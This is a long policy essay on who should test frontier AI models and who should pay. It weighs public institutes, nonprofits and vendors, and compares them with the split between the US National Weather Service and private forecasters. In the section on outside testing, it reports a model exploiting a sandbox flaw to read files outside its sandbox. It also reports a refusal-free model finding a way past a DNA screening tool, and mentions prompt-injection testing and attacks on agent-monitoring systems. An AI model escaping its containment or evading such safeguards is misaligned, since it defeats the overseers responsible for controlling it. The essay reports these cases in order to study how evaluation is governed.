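# Government AI evaluators and commercial evaluation vendors: who should test AI models, and who should pay

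## Who tests AI models, who pays them, and how the work could be divided

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Before releasing one, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to know whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold. An evaluation is a structured test of any of these things. In red-teaming, the most hostile kind of evaluation, people or programs try to make the model misbehave or to get past its safeguards.

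Developers do much of this testing themselves. Because they also earn money from releasing the models, governments, customers and many researchers want somebody else to test them too. People disagree about who that should be and who should pay. The two disputes are linked because whoever pays a tester usually wants something from the testing.

### The evaluators and the jobs they could share

Outside evaluators come in three kinds. A public institute is a government body that tests AI models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. A nonprofit evaluator has no owners to pay and is usually funded by donations and grants. Examples include METR, which studies what AI agents can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological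 dangers. A vendor is a for-profit company that sells evaluations, red-teaming or audits. One example is Irregular, which tests whether models can hack real software.

Testing AI models involves several jobs, which different people can do. Someone has to set the standard by deciding what a sound test looks like and how much danger is too much. Public institutes have started to address the first question. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, introduces guidance from an international network of such institutes for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses.

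Someone also has to build the test, and someone has to run it, which takes computing power and access to the model. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) presents this exercise as a warning. It also examines twelve African evaluation projects and finds that people who designed a test without controlling the computing, money and model access behind it achieved partial independence at most.

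Auditing a developer is a separate job from testing its models. An audit compares the developer's claims, records and practices with a stated standard, and model tests may be only one part of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine whole companies, partly because a model can do harm while it is still used only inside the company.

Someone must also interpret the results, and someone must be able to act on them. Often the developer does both. During outside testing, a partner saw Anthropic's model Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic itself rated the incident as low severity and published it in a 2026 system card, a developer's description of a model's tests and risks. Governments can also act, using whatever laws are available. According to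 the think tank Third Way, the US government issued an export control directive against another Anthropic model, Fable 5, on June 12, 2026. Third Way also notes that developers submit models to CAISI voluntarily.

All these jobs together make up assurance, the business of giving outsiders justified confidence in a system.

### One model on its way to release

A developer that has trained a new model and plans to release it in eight weeks would start with tests by its own staff, at its own expense. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes two stages of in-house testing. The first assesses what a malicious user could do with the model, and the second assesses the safeguards. Outsiders may contribute to either stage.

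In the second week, the developer grants pre-deployment access, which is permission to test the model before the public can use it. The public institute starts testing at taxpayer expense. How much it can find out depends on the time available, because the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tiers of testing that each take longer to complete. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand. A big jump in ability calls for full red-teaming by specialists and perhaps an uplift study, which measures whether people do a task better with the model's help than without it. This work can take several more weeks. A model that raises concerns at every stage could take up the whole eight weeks. Even then, the institute would not certify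 the model as safe, because it considers the science too young for that.

SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the model's knowledge of biology. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI turned off the filters that block hazardous biology questions, supplied a second version of the model with no trained tendency to refuse, and gave advice on getting the best performance from both. SecureBio kept control of its methods. The report doesn't say who paid for the testing. In general, donors have covered much of the cost of independent testing, but an article in Tech Policy Press calls their support unpredictable and too small for the job.

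A vendor runs the hacking tests under a contract with the developer. Irregular worked with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes the scores but no payment terms. OpenAI also worked with a second vendor, Gray Swan, to test whether malicious instructions planted in outside content could hijack the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

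Several kinds of evaluator often work on one model. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists its own evaluations alongside those by AISI and by Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behavior. In the last week, our imagined developer gathers the reports, writes the system card and decides whether to release the model. Afterwards, businesses that want to rely on the model can hire their own testers, and an auditor may check whether the company followed its procedures.

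### What changes with the payer

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from what it finds. A vendor paid by a developer is in this position, since an alarming report may lose it the next contract. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes the same pressure on any outside evaluator that needs steady business from the companies it tests. Developers can reduce this pressure by paying evaluators whatever they find. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline the money, but they still depend on OpenAI to invite them and to approve what they publish.

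If a government pays the vendor, the vendor has an incentive to please officials instead of developers. That is an improvement as long as the vendor doesn't also sell to developers, which is hard to avoid in a small industry. It also makes the government's honesty more important. Regulatory capture occurs when a public authority comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. A public institute would be captured if it withheld a bad result so that developers would keep giving it access, and any vendor's report released through that institute would be compromised too.

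A customer that uses the model, such as a hospital chain, has a good motive to want accurate results, because it bears some of the loss if the model fails. But Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators see no more of a model than ordinary users do, and a vendor hired by a hospital would rarely get more access. The hospital also has little reason to test for dangers that fall on other people. It will pay to learn whether the model invents drug doses, but no customer budgets for testing whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, even though that risk affects everyone.

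Economists would call knowledge of that last kind a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and a seller cannot easily keep non-payers from benefiting. Private buyers therefore pay for too little of it. Inspect, the testing software that AISI gives away, is a small example of a public good. Customer demand can still help fund testing indirectly. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester, as proof that manufacturers will pay for certification when buyers avoid goods without it.

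Publicly funded testing can displace private testing, an effect called crowding out. If AISI tested every model's hacking ability for free, developers would have less reason to hire Irregular, and Irregular would have less reason to train more testers. Thurnherr and colleagues claim only that tests developed inside a public institute do nothing to encourage other suppliers.

### Lessons from nine auditing regimes

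In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for a rule in industries that already have auditors. They examined nine regimes: airliner certification, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, large online platforms, and three for cybersecurity (at nuclear plants, on the power grid and among defense contractors). The platform rules are European and the other eight regimes are American. For each regime, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

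They then rated each industry on several factors, four of which make up what they call criticality: how badly outsiders could get hurt, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies do more of the work where criticality is high and a few firms dominate the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

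The reason is that a public body, or an auditor it appoints, is more independent of the company but slower and harder to expand. The delay is worth it when a missed fault could kill third parties and the company's claims are hard to check. Speed and volume matter more for radio devices, which are numerous and have well-understood risks. The scheme therefore has three steps: deciding whether the audit is critical; if it is not, working out who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them cheaply; and then choosing the type of auditor that fits.

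Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take a direct part in AI tests that bear on critical risks such as national security, involve sensitive information, and need gray-box or white-box access (partial or full access to a model's inner workings). Private auditors, subject to public accreditation and penalties for bad work, would handle governance audits, most security audits, and black-box tests such as standard benchmarks, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

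Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how well any of the regimes works, so the nine cases show where governments do step in, which is weaker evidence about where they should. The rating for advanced AI also varies widely. On an average of all the factors, running from 1 to 3, it scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, compared with 1.43 for company accounts, 1.5 for securities and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. Two people who disagree about the catastrophic scenarios can both follow the three steps correctly and end up with different auditors.

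The public half of the scheme is expensive as well. Stein and colleagues estimate, by comparison with similar industries, that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. Third Way puts CAISI's total budget at $15 million. Divided among 200 people, that would be $75,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

Brundage and colleagues would leave even deep-access work mostly to private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, in a system "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain specialists and to keep up with new models, and that a state that both regulates and audits AI concentrates too much power. Several of the contributors work at organizations that might be hired to do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their point about hiring is still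 strong, and they accept that private auditing without public oversight would be inadequate.

### The Oxford Martin scheme

In a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues ask the narrower question of who should develop each test. That work includes writing the questions, finding ways to draw out a model's full ability and deciding how to score the results. The memo adapts the earlier framework, and Robert Trager helped write both, so it is not an independent second opinion. It compares four arrangements.

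| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A public institute | Secure, independent, able to use classified information | Expensive; does not build up other suppliers |
| A public institute with contracted experts | Specialist skill, easier oversight, classified information still usable | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Outside parties with grants from institutes or developers | Room to experiment; several teams can repeat each other's work | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
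| The developer | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; weaker oversight |

Thurnherr and colleagues mention nine criteria for choosing among these but number only eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how well the candidate's incentives fit with preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: how much model access it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it requires, and how easily someone else can verify the finished test.

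Officials then choose in two stages. First, they rule out candidates that cannot do the work, for example because they lack a security clearance. Next, they ask which of the rest would be quickest and which are independent enough. If the favorite's interests differ from the public's, they also ask whether, and how soon, a public body would notice that a test did not work. This last question is the memo's most useful idea, because a conflict of interest does much less damage when somebody can check the test. A developer can therefore safely build some tests of its own models.

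### A bioweapons test and an audit of procedures

One example is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, with the testers free to examine the model's inner workings. Under the nine-regime scheme, this test has the highest level of criticality, and a public body or its appointees should run and judge it, perhaps with senior people from the developer on the team. Thurnherr and colleagues use almost the same example and agree. They argue that the institute should build the test in-house because the work could need classified information, which government weapons experts already have.

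The two proposals agree less if the testers instead run an uplift study that uses only unclassified information. Thurnherr and colleagues would have institutes fund several outside teams, and perhaps also require developers to build verifiable tests, because nothing is secret, special access is unnecessary and few people have the skill. Under the nine-regime scheme, the possible harm is as great as before, which favors a public body, but the shallow access favors the market. Stein and colleagues leave it unclear which factor should take priority.

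SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol raises a harder problem for separating black-box tests from other tests, because it shows that black-box tests can also produce sensitive results. The tests in SecureBio's summary used questions and tasks and did not inspect the model's internals. The version without refusals still reliably found a known but inconvenient way past a commercial screening tool that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, though the version meant for release refused the task. The Oxford Martin criteria work better here because they treat access and sensitivity separately.

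An audit could check whether a developer monitors its own AI agents in the way its published safety policy describes. Stein and colleagues would class this as a governance audit and assign it to a private auditor under public supervision, because other industries have done such audits for years, the evidence is mostly documents, and little of it would hurt the public if it leaked. Thurnherr and colleagues write about model tests, so their criteria apply only loosely here, but they also suggest that an outside party with a grant or a contract could write the audit. The work needs no clearance, compliance skills are common, and an official can read an audit plan and tell whether it is sound.

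Some audits already go beyond reviewing documents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's agent-monitoring systems with the company's cooperation, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this kind of inside access continuous. A list of weaknesses in a monitoring system is dangerous in the wrong hands, so an audit of procedures can turn into a security test partway through. By the nine-regime logic, it should then move toward the public end. The paper recommends sending serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board, and to a government body only later, as the practice matures and where other checks have failed.

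### Six questions for every case

Both schemes are mainly about who does the work. Two arrangements with the same tester can still differ in every other respect, and paying for a tester is a different power from choosing one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), on private bodies that would assess developers under government rules, includes a recommendation that companies fund their evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Six questions keep these powers apart, whether the case is an AI model, a weather forecast or an aircraft. Here they are with answers for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol:

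1. **Who sets the standard?** SecureBio picked its own methods and aimed to follow guidelines from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI's internal framework defines how much ability counts as dangerous.
2. **Who tests?** SecureBio, in addition to OpenAI's own staff.
3. **Who chooses the tester?** OpenAI.
4. **Who pays?** SecureBio does not say. OpenAI's stated policy is to offer payment to every outside assessor.
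5. **Who sees the results?** OpenAI, and then the public, through a summary and a longer report. Under its usual terms OpenAI approves such publications first.
6. **Who can act on them?** OpenAI, unless a government steps in.

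## The US National Weather Service and private forecasters

Americans get weather forecasts from the National Weather Service and from companies that partly compete with it, and the two sides have argued over how to divide the work since the 1940s. The Weather Service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), is part of the Commerce Department, as is CAISI. Forecasting is much older than AI testing, so people have had time to try several arrangements and see what went wrong.

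### From weather balloons to ski resorts

Government satellites, radars and ground stations take weather readings around the clock, and staff launch balloons that carry instruments up through the atmosphere. Computer models turn the readings into predictions, which government forecasters use to write public forecasts and, when the weather looks dangerous, to issue warnings. Taxpayers fund all of this. The Weather Service cost them $782 million in 2004, according to ABC News' *Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access* (2005).

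The agency gives away its data, model output and forecasts. Companies use them to build products for particular customers, such as snow forecasts for one ski resort or hourly updates for a power plant in a hurricane's path. Broadcasters also use the free material, and the government needs their help to reach people. When tornadoes struck Oklahoma and Kansas on May 3, 1999, Oklahoma City television stations stayed on the air, relayed the official warnings and added pictures from private radars. At least 45 people died. *Fair Weather* (2003), a National Research Council study that later changed the industry's rules, reports that a NOAA scientist thought the toll might have been 15 to 20 times higher without this cooperation.

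*Legal, Social, Policy, and Economic Framework*, a chapter of that National Academies study, explains why the government pays for the shared part. Weather data cost a lot to collect ($88 million in fiscal 2003) and almost nothing to copy. A company that owned all the instruments would have a monopoly and, judging by experience in Europe, still couldn't recover its costs. If it sold warnings, some people wouldn't buy them and would be in danger. Weather data are therefore a public good, like knowing whether a model could help a stranger make a pathogen. A crop-spraying forecast for a few farmers is not a public good, because the seller can withhold it from anyone who doesn't pay.

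Courts usually find the government immune when somebody sues over a bad forecast, but private forecasters can be held liable for carelessness or dishonesty. They therefore limit their liability by contract and buy insurance.

The six questions have different answers for the two kinds of forecast:

| | Public forecasts and warnings | Tailored forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The Weather Service | The customer and the company, by contract |
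| Who makes the forecast? | The Weather Service | A company, mostly from government data |
| Who chooses the forecaster? | Congress, by law | The customer |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The customer |
| Who sees the results? | Everyone | The customer |
| Who can act on them? | Everyone, including emergency officials | The customer |

The division between public and private roles has never been this clear in practice. Until 2000, four companies distributed the government's radar data under contract, and private users got a lower-resolution version than the Weather Service had. The agency then took over distribution. Commercial aircraft also supply data to the government, whose models were using about 100,000 of their observations a day by 2003.

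### A ban that each side read differently

Meteorologists who had served in the Second World War came home and started selling forecasts. In 1948 the government's Weather Bureau, the forerunner of the National Weather Service, told its offices to leave "individualized services" to these private forecasters. The agency restated this position in 1978, and more firmly in its *1991 Policy Statement on the Weather Service/Private Sector Roles*, which it wrote with the privatization branch of the White House budget office.

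The 1991 policy made the agency the single "official" voice for warnings about life-threatening weather. Under the policy, the agency would also not compete when a service "is currently provided or can be provided by commercial enterprises". But the same document listed forecasts for the general public among the agency's duties, and companies could already provide those. Some companies concluded from the non-competition rule that the agency should stop publishing anything they could sell, while the agency concluded only that it should refuse to tailor forecasts for a ski resort or a sports team.

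The companies' specific complaints show how hard the line was to apply. One company said it had developed an ultraviolet index in 1994 and that the Weather Service then rushed out its own. NOAA replied that the Environmental Protection Agency had asked for a public index in early 1993, before the company's project began. In 1999 health groups and members of Congress asked the Weather Service to expand its index from 58 cities to 160. It refused, but released the underlying data so that companies could cover the rest of the country. That was probably the right decision, although it took years of meetings to reach.

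Another company objected to free government forecasts for 7 and 14 days ahead. It repeated a joke by Joel Myers, the head of the forecasting company AccuWeather, that the government would forecast 28 days and leave companies to sell the 29th. NOAA answered that protecting life and property meant predicting as far ahead as science allowed. Both had a point, because as forecasting improves, the free public service expands into what used to be premium products, and companies that invested in those products lose their advantage.

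### The advice in *Fair Weather*

The Weather Service asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the problem. The council recommended dropping the ban on competition because the ability to do a job was a poor test of who should do it. Companies could now do much of what the agency legitimately did, as well as many things they chose not to do because other work was more profitable. The public might also be better off with a government service even where a company offered the same thing.

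The Council thought any detailed list of roles would quickly go out of date as technology changed. It wanted a policy that set out how the agency would make decisions, with early notice to everyone affected, an independent advisory committee that included companies and users, and regular meetings hosted by a neutral body such as the American Meteorological Society.

The Council still recommended some boundaries. It said the government should keep collecting data, issuing forecasts and warnings, and setting data standards. The market should supply products that mattered only to particular customers, and the agency needed a procedure for dropping them. The Council defended free public forecasts by arguing that forecasters have to make them anyway to know when to issue a warning, and that taxpayers have already paid for them.

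The study is weaker on how much harm the competition did. The Council received little quantitative evidence that the government had hurt private companies financially, but it also had little data on what each sector spent. It did see a risk in the government withdrawing too far. After Congress told the Weather Service in the 1990s to stop producing specialized forecasts for farmers, some state governments took over the work and others did not.

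NOAA largely took the advice. It published a draft policy in January 2004 and received 1,473 comments, of which at least 1,190 supported the draft and 176 opposed it, according to Route Fifty's *NOAA updates policy on weather info dissemination* (2004). The final policy, signed that December, did not ban competition. NOAA promised only to give "due consideration" to what companies could do and to consult them before making significant changes. It also committed to publishing data in open formats. Nextgov's *Value add?* (2005) describes this as a reversal of the agency's long practice of supplying proprietary formats to a limited number of companies for resale.

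Private meteorologists were uneasy. The president of their national council, John Toohey-Morales, predicted that the agency might expand without limit unless there were clear boundaries. Keith Seitter, who ran the American Meteorological Society, told Government Executive, in *NOAA pledges to better disseminate weather information* (2004), that the policy had a "high degree of fuzziness", but that this might be what a changing field needed.

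### Senator Santorum's bill

On April 14, 2005, Rick Santorum, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, introduced the *National Weather Services Duties Act of 2005* to restore the ban and put it into law. The bill would have stopped the government from offering any weather product or service that "is or could be provided by the private sector". It made exceptions for "severe weather forecasts and warnings designed for the protection of life and property", for products and services that the Commerce Secretary found companies were unwilling or unable to provide, and for those required by an international aviation agreement.

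The exception was narrower than it looks, because the bill listed data collection among the Weather Service's duties but did not exempt it from the ban. The bill also defined a "product or service" to include devices that sense the weather. Read literally, it gave a company that could run a radar network grounds to ask the government to stop running its own. AccuWeather wasn't asking for that, but the Commerce Secretary would have had to decide how to interpret the wording.

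Pennsylvania-based AccuWeather was the bill's best-known supporter, and its case was better than most newspaper coverage suggested. Investors are reluctant to fund a product that the government may give away next year. Barry Myers, the company's executive vice president and Joel's brother, credited the 1991 policy with an explosion of new commercial services. He also asked why a utility company that needed special forecasts should get them at public expense. He thought the government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on duplication while neglecting its main job. Philadelphia Magazine's *Weather Man* reports that he cited a flash flood that killed six people on the Kansas Turnpike in August 2003, for which the Weather Service issued no warning, and "grossly inadequate" warnings before the floods from Hurricane Gaston in 2004.

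The company also complained about who got information first. According to Nextgov's *Santorum*, the bill's supporters said the agency sometimes held back snowfall totals and reports from aircraft flying into hurricanes. They found a stronger example that August. On the Saturday evening before Hurricane Katrina hit, the director of the National Hurricane Center telephoned government officials about the storm's severity, almost four hours before the center issued a public hurricane warning. Myers argued in Broadcasting & Cable's *Storm Clouds Over Washington* that the government should tell everybody at the same time.

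The bill would have required simultaneous release. It would also have barred officials from sharing market-moving weather information before publishing it, or from commenting on it afterward outside official channels. The principle is sound, since weather forecasts move crop and energy prices and nobody should profit from a private tip. But the rule was too broad. It could have stopped the hurricane center's director from warning officials who needed to plan an evacuation, and the employees' union feared it would end live interviews with government forecasters. More importantly, equal release has nothing to do with competition, and Congress could have required it without banning any public forecasts.

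Some of the strongest opposition came from another weather company. In *National Weather Service forecasts to be banned?* (2005), Jeff Masters of the Weather Underground wrote that his firm relied on free government forecasts and would probably have to shrink without them. He expected companies with enough forecasters to cover the whole country, such as AccuWeather and the Weather Channel, to benefit most. He also thought private forecasts would get worse. Companies usually check their forecasts against the government's and move them closer when the two differ, which tends to improve them.

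Masters doubted that the ban would save much money either. The Weather Service needs people on duty 24 hours a day to spot severe weather, and they can spot it only by forecasting all the time. Ed Johnson, who wrote the 2004 policy for the agency, made the same point by comparing forecasting to a clock, which is no use if you plug it in only when you want to know the time. The president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objected on principle, saying that his members had already paid for the forecasts through their taxes and would have to pay again.

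The timing of a donation also hurt the bill by making a debatable policy look bought. Joel Myers had given Santorum $2,000 at a fundraiser two days before the senator introduced it. Santorum denied a connection and said he just happened to be holding a fundraiser in Myers's town, as Masters reported in *Update on the National Weather Service Duties Act of 2005*. The sum was small, and Santorum had ordinary reasons to help, since his home state of Pennsylvania had at least 14 commercial weather companies. His spokeswoman said that hundreds of jobs were at stake (Todd R., 2005, *Online data storm brewing at National Weather Service*).

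By June the bill had no co-sponsor. It never left committee, and Santorum lost his seat in 2006. The companies won a smaller concession in January 2006, when NOAA revised its policy to say that it would avoid "duplication and competition in areas not related to the NOAA mission". One member of the public had asked how anything NOAA collected could be unrelated to its mission. NOAA's *Policy on Partnerships in the Provision of Environmental Information* doesn't really answer this. It sends complaints to NOAA's own officials, so companies have a consultation process but no outside body to settle disputes.

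### Appointments, purchases and staff cuts

The dispute continued after the defeat in Congress. In October 2017 President Trump nominated Barry Myers, by then AccuWeather's chief executive, to run NOAA. Myers pledged to sell his stake, but his family had founded the company, and the job would have put him in charge of what his brother once called AccuWeather's main competitor. The nomination showed that a company can still pursue its aims through an appointment after legislation fails. The Senate never held a final vote, and Myers withdrew in November 2019, citing his health.

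Meanwhile, the government began buying more of its weather data from private companies. A 2017 law directed NOAA to test data from commercial satellites, and in 2020 the agency signed its first contracts for a regular supply. These satellites measure how navigation signals bend as they pass through the atmosphere, which reveals its temperature and humidity. Such purchases can add data cheaply, but *Fair Weather* had warned that private collection might make open access harder to maintain. If the seller keeps the right to restrict copying, the government can use the data but can't share them freely.

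The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, went much further in *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), the policy book of its Project 2025. The book proposed breaking up NOAA and having the Weather Service focus on gathering data and "fully commercialize its forecasting operations." AccuWeather said in 2024 that it disagreed with full commercialization.

The largest change so far came from staff cuts. The Weather Service already had more than 600 vacancies at the start of 2025, according to its employees' union, as Good Morning America reported. EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026) reports that about 564 of its 4,369 employees then left between January and April, and that its leaders told the Commerce Department some offices could no longer operate 24 hours a day. In March 2025 the agency also reduced balloon launches for lack of staff. *NOAA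 Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* (Pillion, 2025) reports that the president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared this to leaving bolts out of a steel building, since nobody knows how many can go before it becomes unsafe.

The damage to forecasts is hard to measure, and none of these cases proves that the cuts caused a particular failure. On a Monday in April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City, although that afternoon's forecast had given no chance of any. Several balloon launches in the region had been late or missing that morning. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) treats the missing balloons as a possible cause, but a Weather Service spokesperson said that NOAA's models showed no sign of getting worse. An audit of the deadly July 2025 floods in Texas found that the agency gave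 one community a timely warning and another, just downstream, dangerously little notice. The auditors also confirmed significant vacancies, according to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood*. During a tornado outbreak in March, however, the responsible offices were fully staffed and issued warnings as threats appeared, the Miami Herald reported.

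The government has been trying to rebuild the National Weather Service's staff. It hired more than 200 meteorologists and hydrologists in the six months to May 2026 and was recruiting another 206, according to *Storm Season Is Here and the National Weather Service Is Short-Handed* (Dance, Jones and Graff, 2026). Even so, the agency had about 300 fewer of these specialists in early April than in late 2024. Most of the open jobs are entry-level, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*, so the agency is regaining staff faster than it is regaining experience. Companies can't easily fill the gap, because television and smartphone forecasts depend on the same government data.

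### Forecasts get scored and AI evaluations mostly don't

Anyone can check a weather forecast the next day. Meteorologists often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain gets 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. After a few months, a customer can tell a good forecaster from a bad one without understanding meteorology.

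This works because rain is common. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain every day, another gives 50%, and 20 dry days follow. If the days are independent, that run is about 127,000 times more likely under the first forecaster's probabilities than under the second's. Now suppose one AI evaluator puts the chance that releasing a model leads to a catastrophe at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Twenty releases without a catastrophe are only 1.2 times more likely under the lower estimate. Even if the higher estimate is right, the evaluator who gave it could look alarmist for decades.

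Warnings of rare events are hard to check in weather forecasting too. *Fair Weather* criticized a government system that counted one fallen six-foot tree as confirmation of a warning for winds of 55 knots or more. Some claims about AI, however, can be checked quickly. If a vendor reports that a model's safeguards are hard to break and strangers break them the weekend after release, the test was clearly inadequate. A government can safely leave more of this kind of testing to the market. It has less reason to trust the market with a finding that a model cannot help build a biological weapon, because that finding may be wrong for years before anyone notices.

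The National Research Council was cautious about comparisons. It thought weather forecasting might be unique, partly because the science was mature enough for people to rely on forecasts every day. The science of AI testing is much younger, so customers of an AI testing vendor have less evidence for judging its results.

### Storms don't hire forecasters

A ski resort that buys a snow forecast wants it to be accurate, and the forecast doesn't assess the resort itself. Vendors paid by AI developers face a conflict of interest because they test their own customers' products. In this respect AI testing is closer to factory inspection and credit rating, where the company being assessed has often paid the assessor. AccuWeather's commercial success is therefore good evidence that companies can serve users well, but almost no evidence that they can hold their own customers to a standard.

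Access is an even bigger difference. The atmosphere has no owner who can refuse to let it be measured, and the government owns most of the instruments and gives their data away. A frontier model belongs to its developer, which usually decides who may test it and how closely. A public institute can't build an open information base for the whole industry when its access depends on developers' permission.

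A government evaluator also could not publish everything, even if it owned the models. A weather map stays accurate however many people see it, but a set of test questions may become useless once developers can train on the answers. A detailed account of how a model got around a DNA screening tool could help an attacker. The economic argument for giving data away still applies to testing software such as Inspect, methods and general findings, but it applies poorly to secret questions and dangerous results.

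A closer AI equivalent to the Weather Service would need legal authority to access models, a secure facility to run them, and rules for letting qualified outsiders use the facility. Companies could then use that access to build specialized tests, as private forecasters build on government data. This system would be much harder to create than a data portal, because each developer would give up control of a valuable secret.

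### What AI testing can borrow from the weather

The case against the words "could be provided" applies to AI testing as well as to weather forecasting. Irregular can test hacking ability and SecureBio can test biological knowledge, but that doesn't mean the government should stop testing for them. A company may drop an unprofitable test, leaving a gap like the one left when nobody replaced some of the farm forecasts. It may also have a conflict of interest that a public institute doesn't. And a rule based on what vendors can do would shrink the public role every time a vendor improved, whether or not the public was better off.

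Johnson's comparison with a clock also applies to AI evaluation and is probably the most useful part of the case. People learn to recognize a dangerous storm by forecasting ordinary weather every day. Similarly, evaluators who have never built a test or run one on a harmless model will struggle to tell whether an alarming result is real. This matters for any plan that gives the government a narrow role, such as Scale AI's proposal that vendors run the tests and the government interprets the results. A public institute would need to run some routine tests itself, including some that vendors could run more cheaply, to keep its staff able to judge the rest. This duplication would cost money, but it would also provide a second opinion.

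The advice in *Fair Weather* to rely on a process needs more adjustment for AI. AI changes faster than weather forecasting, so fixed lists of public and private tests would go out of date even sooner. But a consultation process works best when mistakes show up quickly and the parties can correct them. For biological and other catastrophic risks, a few firm duties seem safer, just as the 1991 policy made clear who issued tornado warnings. Any process would also need someone outside the institute to hear complaints, which the companies dealing with NOAA never had.

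AccuWeather's demand for equal treatment also applies to AI testing, with an exception for dangerous details. A public institute shouldn't tell one vendor or investor that a model has failed a test before it tells everyone else. But the developer needs time to fix a dangerous weakness before others learn of it. The hurricane center's call to officials before Katrina suggests a workable compromise, in which the institute first tells the people who can prevent harm and then tells the public soon afterward, on a schedule set in advance.

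The staff cuts show the risk of relying on a small public institute to support a large private market. When many companies build on the same free public service, a cut to its budget hurts all of them at once. The White House proposed about $4.54 billion for NOAA in fiscal 2027, 26% less than Congress provided for 2026. The Weather Service has some protection because it has a legal duty to forecast that dates from 1890, and millions of people notice when it gets the weather wrong. Far fewer people would complain if an AI institute quietly stopped running a difficult test.

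## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government's main office for testing frontier models is part of the Commerce Department, but no statute sets out its duties. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments. Its recent history is evidence on whether taxpayer funding makes an evaluator independent.

### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Observers expected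 the office to switch from safety to speeding up AI, but it was still testing models in May 2026 (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

The office got its third name because the president dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported at the end of September that he would make "superintelligence" the official term, and Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the change as part of an effort to improve the technology's image. The office's new name is the title of its official page as of late November 2026, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page is on the site of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses the office, and still lists a July news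 item under the older, more familiar name, CAISI.

### What CAISI tests

CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including for backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST says CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. An office that promotes American AI abroad has some reason to be lenient with it at home, even if no company pays the office.

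OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had found weaknesses that the two companies then fixed. CAISI can't force a developer to hand over a model, and it can't block a release.

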